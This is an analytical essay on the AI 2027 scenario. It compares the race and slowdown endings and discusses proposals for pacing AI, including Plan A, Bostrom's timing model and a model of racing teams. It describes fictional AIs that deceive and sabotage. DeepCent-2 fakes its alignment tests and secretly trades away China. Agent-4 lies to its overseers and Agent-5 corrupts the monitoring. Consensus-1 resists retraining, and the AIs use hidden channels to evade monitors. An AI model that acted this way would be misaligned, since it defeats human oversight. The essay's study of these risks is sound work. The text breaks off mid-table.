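DeepCent keeps going while OpenBrain slows down. If it followed OpenBrain's path two months behind, it would reach OpenBrain's October level in December, before OpenBrain returned to that level. But American cyberattacks, and the precautions they force on DeepCent, slow it by about 25%. Two months of progress then take about two and two-thirds months, so DeepCent gets there around the end of the year. This estimate is rough, but it agrees with the scenario, where the two companies have AIs of similar capability in December.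 It may overstate DeepCent's pace, since DeepCent has less computing power and falls three months behind by November in the race ending.

OpenBrain avoids falling further behind because the American government gives it much more computing power. In November the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to effectively shut down the advanced AI projects of the five leading American rivals. The rivals sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI-relevant total from 20% to 50%. Their leaders cooperate in return for places in the merged project. DeepCent has about 10%, so OpenBrain's advantage over it grows from 2:1 to 5:1.

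Experiments were the main bottleneck on research, so two and a half times as much computing power should speed research up considerably. The American government therefore makes up for a pause of a few months with one of the largest accelerations in the story. It also stops five other companies from developing frontier systems, which a pause by OpenBrain alone would not do.

The merger creates a different danger, because it gives a few executives and officials control of the world's most powerful AIs, and some of them fantasize about taking over. Readable reasoning helps here too, since it makes it harder for an AI to hide a loyalty to one person. Any change to the Spec needs the approval of the full Oversight Committee, which now has 10 to 20 members. All its members can see the logs of conversations with the AIs, except those of ordinary consumers. These rules reduce the danger that one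 faction will use the AIs against the others, but the committee as a whole still has enormous power.

### From February, the race resumes

By February 2028, Safer-3 gives OpenBrain a multiplier of 200, nearly three times what Agent-4 had when the committee stopped it. DeepCent-1's multiplier is 150. OpenBrain's chief executive consults Safer-3 on most of his decisions, and the President consults it on geopolitics.

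When asked how to proceed, Safer-3 describes three strategies. America could hold back while China builds an overwhelming advantage, race to defeat China, or make a deal. AI 2027 explains that a deal might include slower adoption of AI across society and fewer weapons. Even Safer-3 is unsure whether an unknown problem could make people lose control of its successors, and it thinks more time to proceed cautiously would reduce that risk. After consulting his advisers and the committee, the President chooses to race, the strategy called "We win, they lose".

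Both countries then announce special economic zones like those in the race ending. America makes about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain begins buying factories, and output is projected to reach a million robots a month by mid-year, including vehicles and specialized factory equipment as well as humanoid robots.

In May, OpenBrain publicly releases a smaller but still superhuman version of Safer-4. The public doesn't know that it has instructions to improve their feelings about AI. In the special economic zones, which are already running, AIs watch factory workers through cameras and tell them how to install each machine. The Pentagon gets priority for the new robots. In June, some American diplomats wear earpieces at a summit so that Safer-4 can advise them.

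| Step | Race ending | Slowdown ending | Effect of the slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An AI at Agent-4's October level | October 2027 | January 2028, with Safer-2 | Three months later |
| Senior officials rely on the newest AI for advice | December 2027 | February 2028 | Two months later |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 | Four months later |
| Public release of a superhuman AI | By mid-2028 | May 2028 | About the same time |
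| A million robots a month | By the end of 2028 | Mid-2028, as projected | About six months earlier |
| Treaty that creates Consensus-1 | 2029 | July 2028 | Earlier by at least five months |
| How it ends | Consensus-1 kills almost everyone in mid-2030 | Humans still hold power in 2030 and begin to settle space | |

The slowdown delays superintelligence by about four months, but it doesn't delay public release, and it brings the robot factories forward. OpenBrain releases a version to the public only about a month after Safer-4 becomes superintelligent, compared with a wait of up to about six months in the race ending. If the projection holds, robot production reaches a million a month within about two months of superintelligence, compared with about a year in the race ending. Armies, governments and industry all come to depend on AI at least as fast as they do without the pause.

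The one partial exception is the arms buildup, which slows after America and China agree on a treaty in July, while the number of robots and factories keeps growing. But by the time of the treaty, AIs already control advanced weapons on both sides.

People keep control in the slowdown ending and lose it in the race ending, the opposite of what would happen if control depended on slow release and adoption. AI 2027 therefore implies that rapid deployment is survivable if the AI is aligned. Slower deployment would still make it easier for people to stop an AI they had found to be misaligned.

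### China does not slow down

DeepCent is a useful third case because it never pauses, and it fails in the same ending where OpenBrain succeeds. It knows about Agent-4 and suspects that DeepCent-1 has similar problems. It believes that stopping to check would put it further behind, so it looks for a quick alignment method that reduces performance only slightly.

Hundreds of experts in China and America claim to have a method for aligning AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe alignment as a young field without agreed standards, where a company can almost always find an expert willing to call a method safe. DeepCent has even less expertise than OpenBrain had in August. It adopts a method that seems to everyone present like it will work, and has to hope that its tests would reveal a failure.

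The method fails, and China repeats much of the race ending. By June 2028 its newer model, DeepCent-2, works inside the armed forces, advises the government and has produced a great deal of evidence that it is trustworthy. American diplomats warn their Chinese counterparts that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if they can examine its weights. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse. The Americans then offer tests designed by Safer-4, which China can run in its own datacentres. Older Chinese models run the tests and report that DeepCent-2 is aligned. The diplomats suggest that DeepCent-2 may have sabotaged the tests, since it has effectively been running the datacentres' security, but they do not persuade the Chinese.

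In July DeepCent-2 secretly approaches Safer-4. It admits that it doesn't care about China and offers to betray it for a share of the resources in space. The two AIs agree that Safer-4 will get most of them and DeepCent-2 the rest. To enforce the bargain, they design a new AI, Consensus-1, and chips that can run only Consensus-1. Both countries will replace their old chips with these. Safer-4 reports the whole discussion to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about a peace treaty that seems to give both countries what they want.

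Around 2030, the Chinese government tries to suppress pro-democracy protests, and its own AIs sabotage the effort. A bloodless, drone-assisted coup follows, and then democratic elections. Countries join a world government that is called the United Nations but is obviously under American control.

Even the hopeful slowdown ending contains a partial AI takeover. China's leaders lose power to DeepCent-2, a misaligned AI they trusted until they could no longer resist it. The Chinese population survives because DeepCent-2 is weaker than Safer-4 and doesn't care much what happens on Earth, so it lets the aligned AI decide. But DeepCent-2 permanently acquires part of the resources in space. People can't simply take that share back, because Consensus-1 puts the treaty above any later orders or attempts to retrain it.

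DeepCent also shows that being slower does not by itself make a project safer in this story. By February, American attacks and the precautions against them are slowing Chinese progress by 40%. DeepCent is no safer as a result, because it doesn't use the delay to study its models. The delay also gives its researchers no spare time. They are still trying to catch up, and that pressure leads them to choose a quick method. OpenBrain had time to rebuild its AI because it was ahead. AI 2027 seems to treat spare time as necessary for safety, and DeepCent fails because it lacks that time as well as because it chooses badly.

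### Four combinations of speed and alignment

The endings' names suggest a choice between a fast, misaligned project and a slow, aligned one. The story of the slowdown is more complicated. If "fast" means a research multiplier of at least about 70, Agent-4's level when the committee stops it, the scenario depicts these combinations:

| | Misaligned AI | Aligned AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | The race ending, and DeepCent by February 2028. People lose control. | The slowdown ending from about January 2028, with Safer-2 and its successors. People keep control. |
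| Slow | Safer-1, for about two months and under close watch. Nothing goes wrong. | Neither ending depicts this. |

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain uses a misaligned model, Safer-1, while it is slow. By the time it has an aligned model, it is back to about Agent-4's speed, and a month later it is much faster. People survive the slow period because they can read Safer-1's thoughts, and the fast period because Safer-2's successors have the right goals.

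The table also lacks the case that would best test whether pace matters on its own. Suppose the committee had cut OpenBrain's multiplier from 70 to 20 by taking away some of Agent-4's computing power, but had brought in no outside researchers, left the shared memory open and trained no readable model. Agent-4 would presumably still have tried to make its successor loyal to itself, only more slowly. The safety team would have had more time to catch it, but neither ending shows whether ten people with their old tools would have succeeded.

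Kokotajlo and Lifland write that most real AI companies are arguably aiming for something like the race ending, on the assumption that their AIs will not be misaligned. They got the impression from conversations with people at these companies that most don't think they will need to slow down at all. On that view, OpenBrain's mistake would be how it trained Agent-4, and the pause would be a slow way to correct it.

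### What two stories can test

The slowdown ending doesn't isolate the effect of pace, because it changes more than the speed of development. After the committee's vote, OpenBrain changes its speed, its staff, how its AIs communicate, and how it designs and trains its models. The government changes who owns the computing power and who controls the AIs. Any of these changes might be responsible for the better outcome, or several might be needed together. Locking the AIs' shared memory, for instance, helps only because someone then questions the isolated copies, and the questioning might fail without experts who can tell a real explanation from a false one.

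AI 2027 also uses a different method for each ending, since only the slowdown ending began from the assumption that humans would keep control. Kokotajlo and Lifland say it was harder to write because they had to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. Some of the difference between the endings may therefore come from the change in method rather than the different vote.

Starting from success can also make a slowdown look more reliable than the authors believe it is. Their method asks how likely a slowdown is, given that humans keep control. A committee facing the vote would want to know how likely humans are to keep control, given that it slows down. The two are related by Bayes' rule:

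P(control | slowdown) = P(slowdown | control) × P(control) / P(slowdown).

In a made-up set of 100 possible futures, the company slows down in 30 and races in 70. Humans keep control in three of the slowdown futures and one of the race futures. Three of the four successes include a slowdown, so a writer looking for a typical success would naturally include one, even though 27 of the 30 slowdowns fail. Slowing down is still much better in this example, with a 10% chance of success against less than 2%, but someone who read only a story about one of the successes wouldn't learn about the failures.

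*AI 2027* acknowledges that its slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about technical alignment, and describes it as muddling through with luck, hard work and "virtuous people winning power struggles". It also says it is very plausible that nobody would have caught Agent-4, in which case there would have been no memo or vote for either ending to start from.

A later AI Futures Project scenario changes two of the conditions that make the pause possible. It considers what happens if Agent-4 resists being shut down, and it puts OpenBrain's American rivals closer behind, which leaves less time for a pause. By the estimate above, OpenBrain needs about three months to return to its October level. Rivals one month behind would pass it well before then unless they also stopped or the government took over their projects.

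The AI 2027 team recommends much slower development than either ending depicts. In Axios' *First look* (2026), a July report on their proposals, Larsen called for development to take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. The proposals include an international deal and a slowdown that America and China can verify. In the slowdown ending, diplomats discuss such a deal in December 2027 but fail to agree, partly because neither government wants to appear to be giving in. OpenBrain gains its few months by using up its lead, and after that competition determines how much time anyone has.

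## The case that more time is what prevents takeover

In April 2028, six months after the vote in the slowdown ending, some of OpenBrain's staff beg for more time to study their first superintelligence, but the company goes ahead. People who think pace decides the outcome can argue that even the hopeful ending becomes a gamble here. Better methods were enough over the winter, but by spring the people judging the results could no longer keep up.

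### What AI labour cannot speed up

A safety result is useful only once the people in charge have good reason to believe it. AIs can run an experiment and write it up overnight, but someone still has to read the result, look for flaws, argue with a colleague who disagrees, and perhaps repeat the experiment elsewhere. Faster AIs do little to shorten these steps. A company could let AIs judge the results too, but then it would be relying on the systems it set out to check.

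Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives a feel for how much this matters. If a share *h* of a job has to go at human speed and AIs do the rest *s* times faster, the whole job goes

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

times faster. Take *s* = 200, the research multiplier that OpenBrain reaches in February 2028, and suppose people must do just 5% of safety research themselves (an invented figure). Safety research then goes about 18 times faster than it would without AI. Capability research, if nobody insists on checking it, goes 200 times faster. Better AIs barely help, since even infinitely fast ones would only raise the 18 to 20. The company can slow its capability research, or it can look for safe ways to shrink the human share, as OpenBrain does when it builds a model whose reasoning weaker AIs can read and search.

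In the strongest version of this argument, the other changes in the slowdown ending are things people did with the time they had. OpenBrain had to find and vet several dozen researchers, let them read Agent-4's work, and question its frozen copies. In the race ending, Agent-5 is ready about a month after the vote, and even experts with excellent tools might well have failed to do this work that quickly.

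Time is not enough by itself, though, as DeepCent's failure shows.

### When a delay lowers the risk

A delay makes a system safer if people know more about controlling it when it arrives than they would have known without the delay. Call safety knowledge *S* and capability *C*. What counts is how much *S* grows for each unit of *C*:

d*S*/d*C* = (d*S*/d*t*) / (d*C*/d*t*).

If a policy halves the rates at which AI capability and safety knowledge grow, the dangerous system arrives later, but researchers understand it no better when it does. Legislators and the public would have longer to prepare, which would help somewhat, but the technical risk would be the same. To reduce that risk, the policy has to slow capability more than safety knowledge.

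A tax on all computing power could easily fail this test, because safety researchers need computing power too. A ceiling on capability does better because it stops developers from building stronger systems while researchers continue studying the ones they have.

The timing of a delay also matters. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed one. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to any significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal, and that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In the terms above, d*S*/d*t* was close to zero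 in 2023 and is now high. The length of delay one wants depends heavily on how much of what researchers learn from today's models will still hold for a superintelligence, which is harder to determine.

### A ceiling by agreement

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a plan built around such a ceiling. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls it Plan A because it is a recommendation rather than a prediction, though the group thinks it plausible enough to aim for. In the plan's scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not listed as an author, speaks for himself in explaining how the plan works in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

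The deal has to hold up even though the two governments don't trust each other not to cheat. They start with AI chips, which only a few companies design and only a few factories make, all in America, China or countries that depend on one of the two. The governments tell these firms to sell only to licensed customers, and send inspectors. They trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for data centres the size of small cities, which the authors estimate would find 98.5% of the chips. The chips then go to licensed data centres that the other country can audit, with monitoring equipment that would take one or two years to develop.

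| Period in Plan A | What the two countries do | What the time is for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2020s | Sign the deal, trace the chips and open their data centres to each other | Making it hard to cheat |
| Early 2030s | Raise a shared capability ceiling together, as fast as they safely can | Getting AIs strong enough to help with research |
| Mid-2030s | Hold at about the level of the best human minds | Solving alignment, and deciding what values the AIs should have |
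| About 2040 | Give aligned AIs the final say over nuclear weapons and attempted coups | Preventing war or the collapse of the deal before superintelligence |

The long halt in the mid-2030s is central to the plan. Alexander says it lasts about ten years, although the dates leave only about five before 2040. The AIs of this period may not be fully aligned, so the safety case rests on control, which means preventing them from doing great harm even if they want to. Data connections are so slow that an AI would need decades to copy itself out. AIs from other companies and countries monitor everything the AI does and report suspicious behaviour to people. Because nobody is racing, no company has a reason to give up readable chains of thought.

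The first task is to get these AIs to do honest alignment research instead of faking it. Once they do, billions of copies can put in tens of billions of researcher-years. Amdahl's law still limits how much this speeds up progress, because people have to decide whether to believe the results. But they have years to decide, and the AIs whose work they are checking don't get smarter during that time.

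Plan A slows little else. By the mid-2030s the economy roughly doubles each year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work. Everyone in the world can use the AIs. A citizen's dividend replaces wages, starting at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reaching $1.6 million by 2035, after adjusting for steep falls in prices. According to a footnote that a reader quotes beneath the AI Futures Project's announcement, the average person becomes about 200 times richer over the 2030s. That is an average of 70% growth a year, so the annual doubling can apply only to the fastest years.

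The plan puts some limits on adoption. Both countries confine the most explosive growth to special economic zones that everyone can inspect, partly so that neither outgrows the other. In Alexander's example, America grows 150% a year and China 100%. If their economies started at the same size, America's would be nine times as large as China's after ten years. Even with these limits, the plan delays AI development by a decade while AI spreads faster than any technology ever has, so it would hardly seem like a slowdown to people living through it.

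### Months, a year or two, or a decade

Amodei's September essay asks for much less than Plan A. He says pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. He wants outside evaluators with employee-like access inside every leading company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then agreements with authoritarian governments where those agreements can be verified. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he would use the extra time for running training and monitoring more carefully, alignment, interpretability, and better testing. The article also describes checkpoints that would require evidence of particular safety properties before a model that reaches a certain capability goes further.

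In a second essay, on 30 November, he proposed a 60-to-90-day waiting period during which developers could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version that exempts safety work, so the wait slows capability research specifically, as the condition above requires.

But the wait is short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, ran the proposals through the AI Futures Project's forecasting model:

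| Slowdown | Median or depicted delay | What it depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks to a superhuman AI researcher; 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | One company |
| A 60–90 day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months; 3.5–5 months | American law |
| The slowdown ending | About 4 months to superintelligence | OpenBrain's lead, and attacks on DeepCent |
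| Amodei's first essay | "An extra year or two" | Coordination between companies, with government help |
| Plan A | 10 years | A verified deal between America and China |

The modelled delays are very uncertain, and the estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. Anthropic has also announced a six-week delay to training one model, but by the same modelling this would set dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, because the rest of the research carries on. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85, which makes the slowdown much smaller.

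Even the extra year or two might be hard to get. Amodei estimates that American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, as reported in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A slowdown in America alone could therefore use up the whole lead and still be too short. To lengthen the lead, Amodei backs restrictions on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and stronger protection against theft of models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

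Lifland doubts that AI companies are within a year or two of knowing how to align a superintelligence, even with AIs helping. He thinks that making the risk of takeover very small would take many years, far more time than any American lead could provide, so he concludes that a deal with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that America is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as America could without losing.

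The two men disagree mainly about how hard alignment is. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and that Anthropic's strategy only makes sense if the claim is true. The complaint seems fair, but nobody has shown that solving alignment takes ten years either. Plan A says its pace would be slower or faster if the calculations behind it changed.

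### A model of how long to wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate how long to delay superintelligence. He compares superintelligence to a dangerous operation for an illness that will otherwise kill the patient. Waiting may make the operation safer, but the patient may die first. He counts only the interests of people alive today, and his simplest model adds up how long they can expect to live.

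Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left, so the yearly chance of dying is *m*₀ = 1/40, or 2.5%. If superintelligence works, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and *m*₁ = 1/1400. If it goes wrong, everybody dies at once. The chance of that is *p*₀ today and falls by a fraction *g* each year as safety research advances, so after *t* years it is *p*₀e^(−*rt*), where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). The expected number of years left is then

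*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁.

The first part is the life people can expect before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to launch:

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch immediately.

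If the risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year, then *r* is 0.105, the expression in brackets is 2.68, and the best wait is about 9.4 years. By then the risk is down to 18.6%. About a fifth of the people alive at the start have died of ordinary causes, but the wait raises average life expectancy, counted from the start, from 700 years to about 910. Waiting another year would cut the risk by slightly less than two percentage points, which isn't worth a 2.5% chance of dying first. With a starting risk of 20%, the best wait is only about eight months.

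The answer depends a lot on how fast safety improves. Starting from 50%, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

Long delays are best when safety research progresses at a moderate pace. If it makes almost no progress, waiting leads to more deaths and adds little safety. If it progresses very fast, a short wait is enough.

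Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves steadily. He expects safety research to advance rapidly once researchers can study the finished system and use it in their work, and later to bring diminishing returns. He therefore favours building the system quickly and pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. This fits Amodei's view that a pause is more useful once there are strong models to experiment on. The pause also resembles the halt in Plan A, though that one comes before superintelligence.

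That difference matters because Bostrom's model puts all the danger at launch. In it, a superintelligence that exists but has not launched kills nobody. In the race ending, Agent-5 corrupts the monitoring and wins over the officials while it is still inside the company, so a pause between building it and releasing it would have started too late to prevent that. The model also assumes that risk falls over time. In the race ending, the extra years would go to Agent-4 and Agent-5, and *r* might be zero or negative. The formula shows how valuable a given rate of safety progress would be, but not that a pause would produce it.

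Readers objected most to the model counting only the lives of existing people. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, several argued that existing people also care about their children and about humanity having a future, so risking everyone's survival for longer lives misrepresents what they want. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this narrow view as the whole truth and was working out what follows from one part of a larger moral picture. When he posted the paper, he also told readers not to fixate on the numbers.

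Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival would wait much longer. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching against other threats to humanity as a whole, which are far less likely in any given year than an individual's death. Suppose those threats add up to 0.1% a year, a made-up figure. With the same 50% starting risk and 10% yearly improvement, the best wait rises from 9.4 years to about 38, and the risk at launch falls to just under 1%. Binder was nevertheless surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be worth taking, and he warned that selfish actors would accept more.

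### Rivals, stockpiled chips and lost years

A company that pauses alone can lose its lead. Bostrom still thinks this is the least harmful kind of pause, because it needs no enforcement and ends by itself when a rival catches up. He puts current leads at a few months, so the pause would be short. A government moratorium can last longer but may push the work into the armed forces or abroad, and an international ban might drive it into secret projects.

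Plan A proposes that both rivals stop together. China would have reasons to agree, because it shares some of America's fears and an enforced tie is better than losing. The weak point is the 1.5% of computing power that inspectors might miss. Plan A calculates that a secret project would need somewhat more than a decade to turn those chips into a decisive advantage. A deal that runs from the late 2020s until 2040 would last about that long, which leaves little margin. Arms agreements don't always last that long either. Astral Codex Ten points out that the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years, while the START treaties held for decades before the last one expired in 2026. And as chips and algorithms improve, a dangerous AI may eventually fit on hardware that no inspector could find. For these reasons, Plan A opposes a fifty-year delay.

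A pause can also lead to very sudden progress when it ends, if factories keep making chips and researchers keep improving algorithms while nobody may train stronger models. Plan A avoids this as long as the deal holds, because the ceiling rises in steps and the new chips run ordinary business under inspection. But the stock of chips would be enormous. Plan A ties the citizen's dividend to computing power, and the dividend rises 64-fold in two years. If the deal collapsed in 2036, both countries would restart the race with far more computing power than when they signed, and with AIs as good as the best human researchers. An intelligence explosion would then probably be faster than the one they avoided in 2030. Dismantling the chip industry would remove this danger at a great cost to the economy, but it would also make any hidden chips much more valuable.

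People would also die during a delay. Bostrom puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, or about 620 million over ten years. This is a serious objection to stopping all AI progress. It is weaker against Plan A, under which AIs at the level of human geniuses are expected to cure many diseases by the mid-2030s. People who can expect to live longer have less reason to hurry. Under Bostrom's own formula, halving the death rate throughout the wait would raise the best delay in the worked example from 9.4 years to about 15 and lower the risk at launch to 10%. Bostrom doubts, however, that near-superintelligent AI would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments have to go through trials and then reach billions of people.

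Whoever enforces a slowdown also gains power. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei spends pages on aligning AIs and none on aligning the officials who could switch them off. He also expects that rules only large companies can afford to follow will protect those companies from competition. Plan A divides the power between two governments and lets each inspect the other, though it gives smaller countries little say.

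### Would anyone carry it out?

The most common doubt about Plan A is political. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that American leaders would have to accept, by about 2028, that there is a race to superintelligence and that policy toward China should center on it. He thought a president was more likely to take over the AI companies, which are unpopular and which the government might be able to seize under existing law. Another reader, in the Effective Altruism Forum's thread on *AI 2040*, suspected that the whole thing was too strange to persuade policymakers.

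The early signs are mixed. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's much milder proposal in September. But President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China called the idea a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Plan A doesn't claim that America will behave this well. It assumes that America acts wisely and requires believable behaviour only from other countries. Alexander says the plan is meant as a minimum standard, so that people can ask whether a politician's own proposal would turn out as well. He also expects governments in a crisis to use whatever plan is ready. That is a reasonable defence of writing the plan down, but it doesn't make the deal any more likely before the crisis.

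The plan has a more awkward dependence on AI advice. In Plan A, voters and politicians keep making good decisions through the 2030s because AI forecasters show them which policies will work. Agent-5 won over the American government in a similar advisory role. Plan A's advisers would at least have readable reasoning, and competing AIs would check them, but people would start to rely on them before anyone had solved alignment.

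In 2040 people still have to decide whether the AIs are aligned well enough to be given the final say over weapons. If they decide wrongly, the delay will only have postponed a takeover. But they would decide after years of studying AIs that had stopped improving, with two governments checking each other's work, whereas OpenBrain had a few weeks and a rival close behind.

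## The case that alignment and oversight do the work

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's safety team exposes Agent-4 within a few weeks of the vote. DeepCent suspects its own AI for months but never learns the truth, because it doesn't pause to investigate. On one reading of AI 2027, this contrast matters more than the amount of time available, because time prevents nothing unless somebody uses it to find and correct misalignment. Someone who reads the story this way may still want a slowdown, but would first ask what the company plans to do with it.

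### What people can read

*AI 2027* gives this reading some support. It says the story would be more optimistic if the first AIs to automate AI research still reasoned in mostly faithful English, a condition that could hold even if the race were just as close. It guesses that companies had kept to readable reasoning because neuralese was inefficient to train, rather than out of caution. A model that learns from existing text can train on every word of a sentence at once, because the earlier words are already there. With neuralese, each step depends on a vector the model computes in the step before, so training goes word by word and uses the chips inefficiently. *AI 2027* forecasts that better techniques would make neuralese worthwhile by April 2027.

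AI 2027 also describes two ways to lose readable reasoning without neuralese. Companies might train models to think in artificial languages that are more efficient than English but hard for people to interpret. Or they might routinely train the written thoughts to look nice, until the AIs become adept at passing each other messages that seem harmless. The second requires no breakthrough, and a slow company could make that mistake as easily as a fast one.

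In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander treats communication between the AIs as what decides the story's outcome. He compares the vectors they send one another to telepathy. These vectors hide both the copies' reasoning and their discussions from researchers. When the AIs have to use English, models of roughly GPT-4's level, which are too simple to plot, could read everything, and the stronger AIs never coordinate a successful plot.

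Monitors can catch AIs that lie in English because the lies can contradict each other, which is how the safety team catches Agent-4's copies lying on Slack. Alexander also thinks that, with luck, weak models could learn to translate neuralese, and monitoring could start again. Otherwise, he hopes researchers debating whether to adopt neuralese will remember that adopting it doomed humanity in the story.

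He also concludes that if events move as fast as in the scenario, a grassroots campaign or a safety law would come too late, so the result depends on a company's leaders, the skill of its alignment team, and how loudly ordinary employees object. He therefore opposes campaigns that urge safety-minded people to quit AI companies, though he says he hasn't checked this view with people who know more. He would also like companies to publish their safety cases, which could raise the number of people examining their plans from tens to hundreds.

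This is good advice for someone who can't change the pace, but it also partly supports the case for slower deployment, since so few people matter in the story because it moves so fast.

### Effort without extra time

Alexander borrows the phrase "ten people on the inside" from a LessWrong post of the same name about how much support safety work might have within a company. The post describes a "safety case" regime, with precautions so thorough that the overall risk would be minimal if every developer took them. According to the post, competition will probably not allow developers to be this conservative. At the other extreme, as the title suggests, a handful of worried employees do what they can.

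Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose conversations with the post's author helped shape it, considers both lead time and the willingness to use it for safety in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). His Plan A is not the AI Futures Project's proposal of the same name. The effects of time and willingness are hard to separate because the two tend to occur together. A government alarmed enough to delay AI for years would probably also fund a lot of safety research, so if the risk were lower in that world, either could be the reason.

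In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's plan suggests spending perhaps 40% of training compute on alignment instead of 1%. If the amount of safety work were simply the share of resources multiplied by time, one month at 40% would achieve as much as 40 months at 1%. A company that stayed at 1% would have to extend the project by more than three years to get the same benefit through delay alone.

That exchange rate surely overstates the value of extra effort, because the first experiments are usually the most useful and some have to wait for the results of others. But it suggests that a company devoting 1% of its compute to alignment could more easily raise that share than delay for a very long time. A company already at 40% could gain at most a factor of two and a half by raising its share, so its alignment work may be limited more by time than by compute.

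### A race without a clock

Companies neglect safety partly because they are racing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of why, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

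A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is large, skill decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and all choose the same *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. Against this, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. Nobody gains by changing course when the two effects balance:

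*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or *s* = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With *μ* = 1, the results are:

| Teams | Enmity | Safety level chosen | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

These figures come from a toy model that does not include timing. If every team finished a year later, with the same rivals and the same temptation to cut corners, each would choose the same precautions and the chance of disaster would not change. A slowdown helps in this model only if it changes the number of teams, their hostility, or what they gain by taking risks. In the slowdown ending, the government's takeover of OpenBrain's five American rivals reduces the number of teams from seven to two, counting DeepCent. At *μ* = 1 and full enmity, that would cut the chance of disaster from 86% to 50%.

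The teams could also agree to be safer. Two fully hostile teams with *μ* = 1 each expect a payoff of 0.25 in the race. If both chose complete safety, each would win half the time and expect 0.5. But a team that secretly cut its own safety to about 0.82 would win two races in three and expect 0.54, so the agreement needs a way to detect cheating.

In the model, information about capability raises the risk of disaster. Two fully hostile teams that know their own capability run a 67% risk at *μ* = 1, compared with 50% when they know neither their own nor each other's. The risk is also 67% if they know both. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind takes risks to stay ahead. This weighs against calls for companies to be more open, although Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can also make it harder to build the trust that an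 agreement needs.

For AI 2027, the model's most doubtful assumption is that a team can always achieve complete safety (*s* = 1) if it is willing to make the necessary sacrifices. OpenBrain's safety staff don't know how to align Agent-4, no matter how much the company sacrifices. Reducing rivalry makes companies willing to be safe, but they still can't reach *s* = 1 if nobody yet knows how.

### How speed displaces safety work

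In a second invented example, speed does harm only by crowding out safety effort. A company has 100 research teams, and building its next system takes 1,200 team-months. The system will have a dangerous flaw that no one knows about, and finding it takes 300 team-months of safety research.

| Situation | System ready after | Safety work done by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
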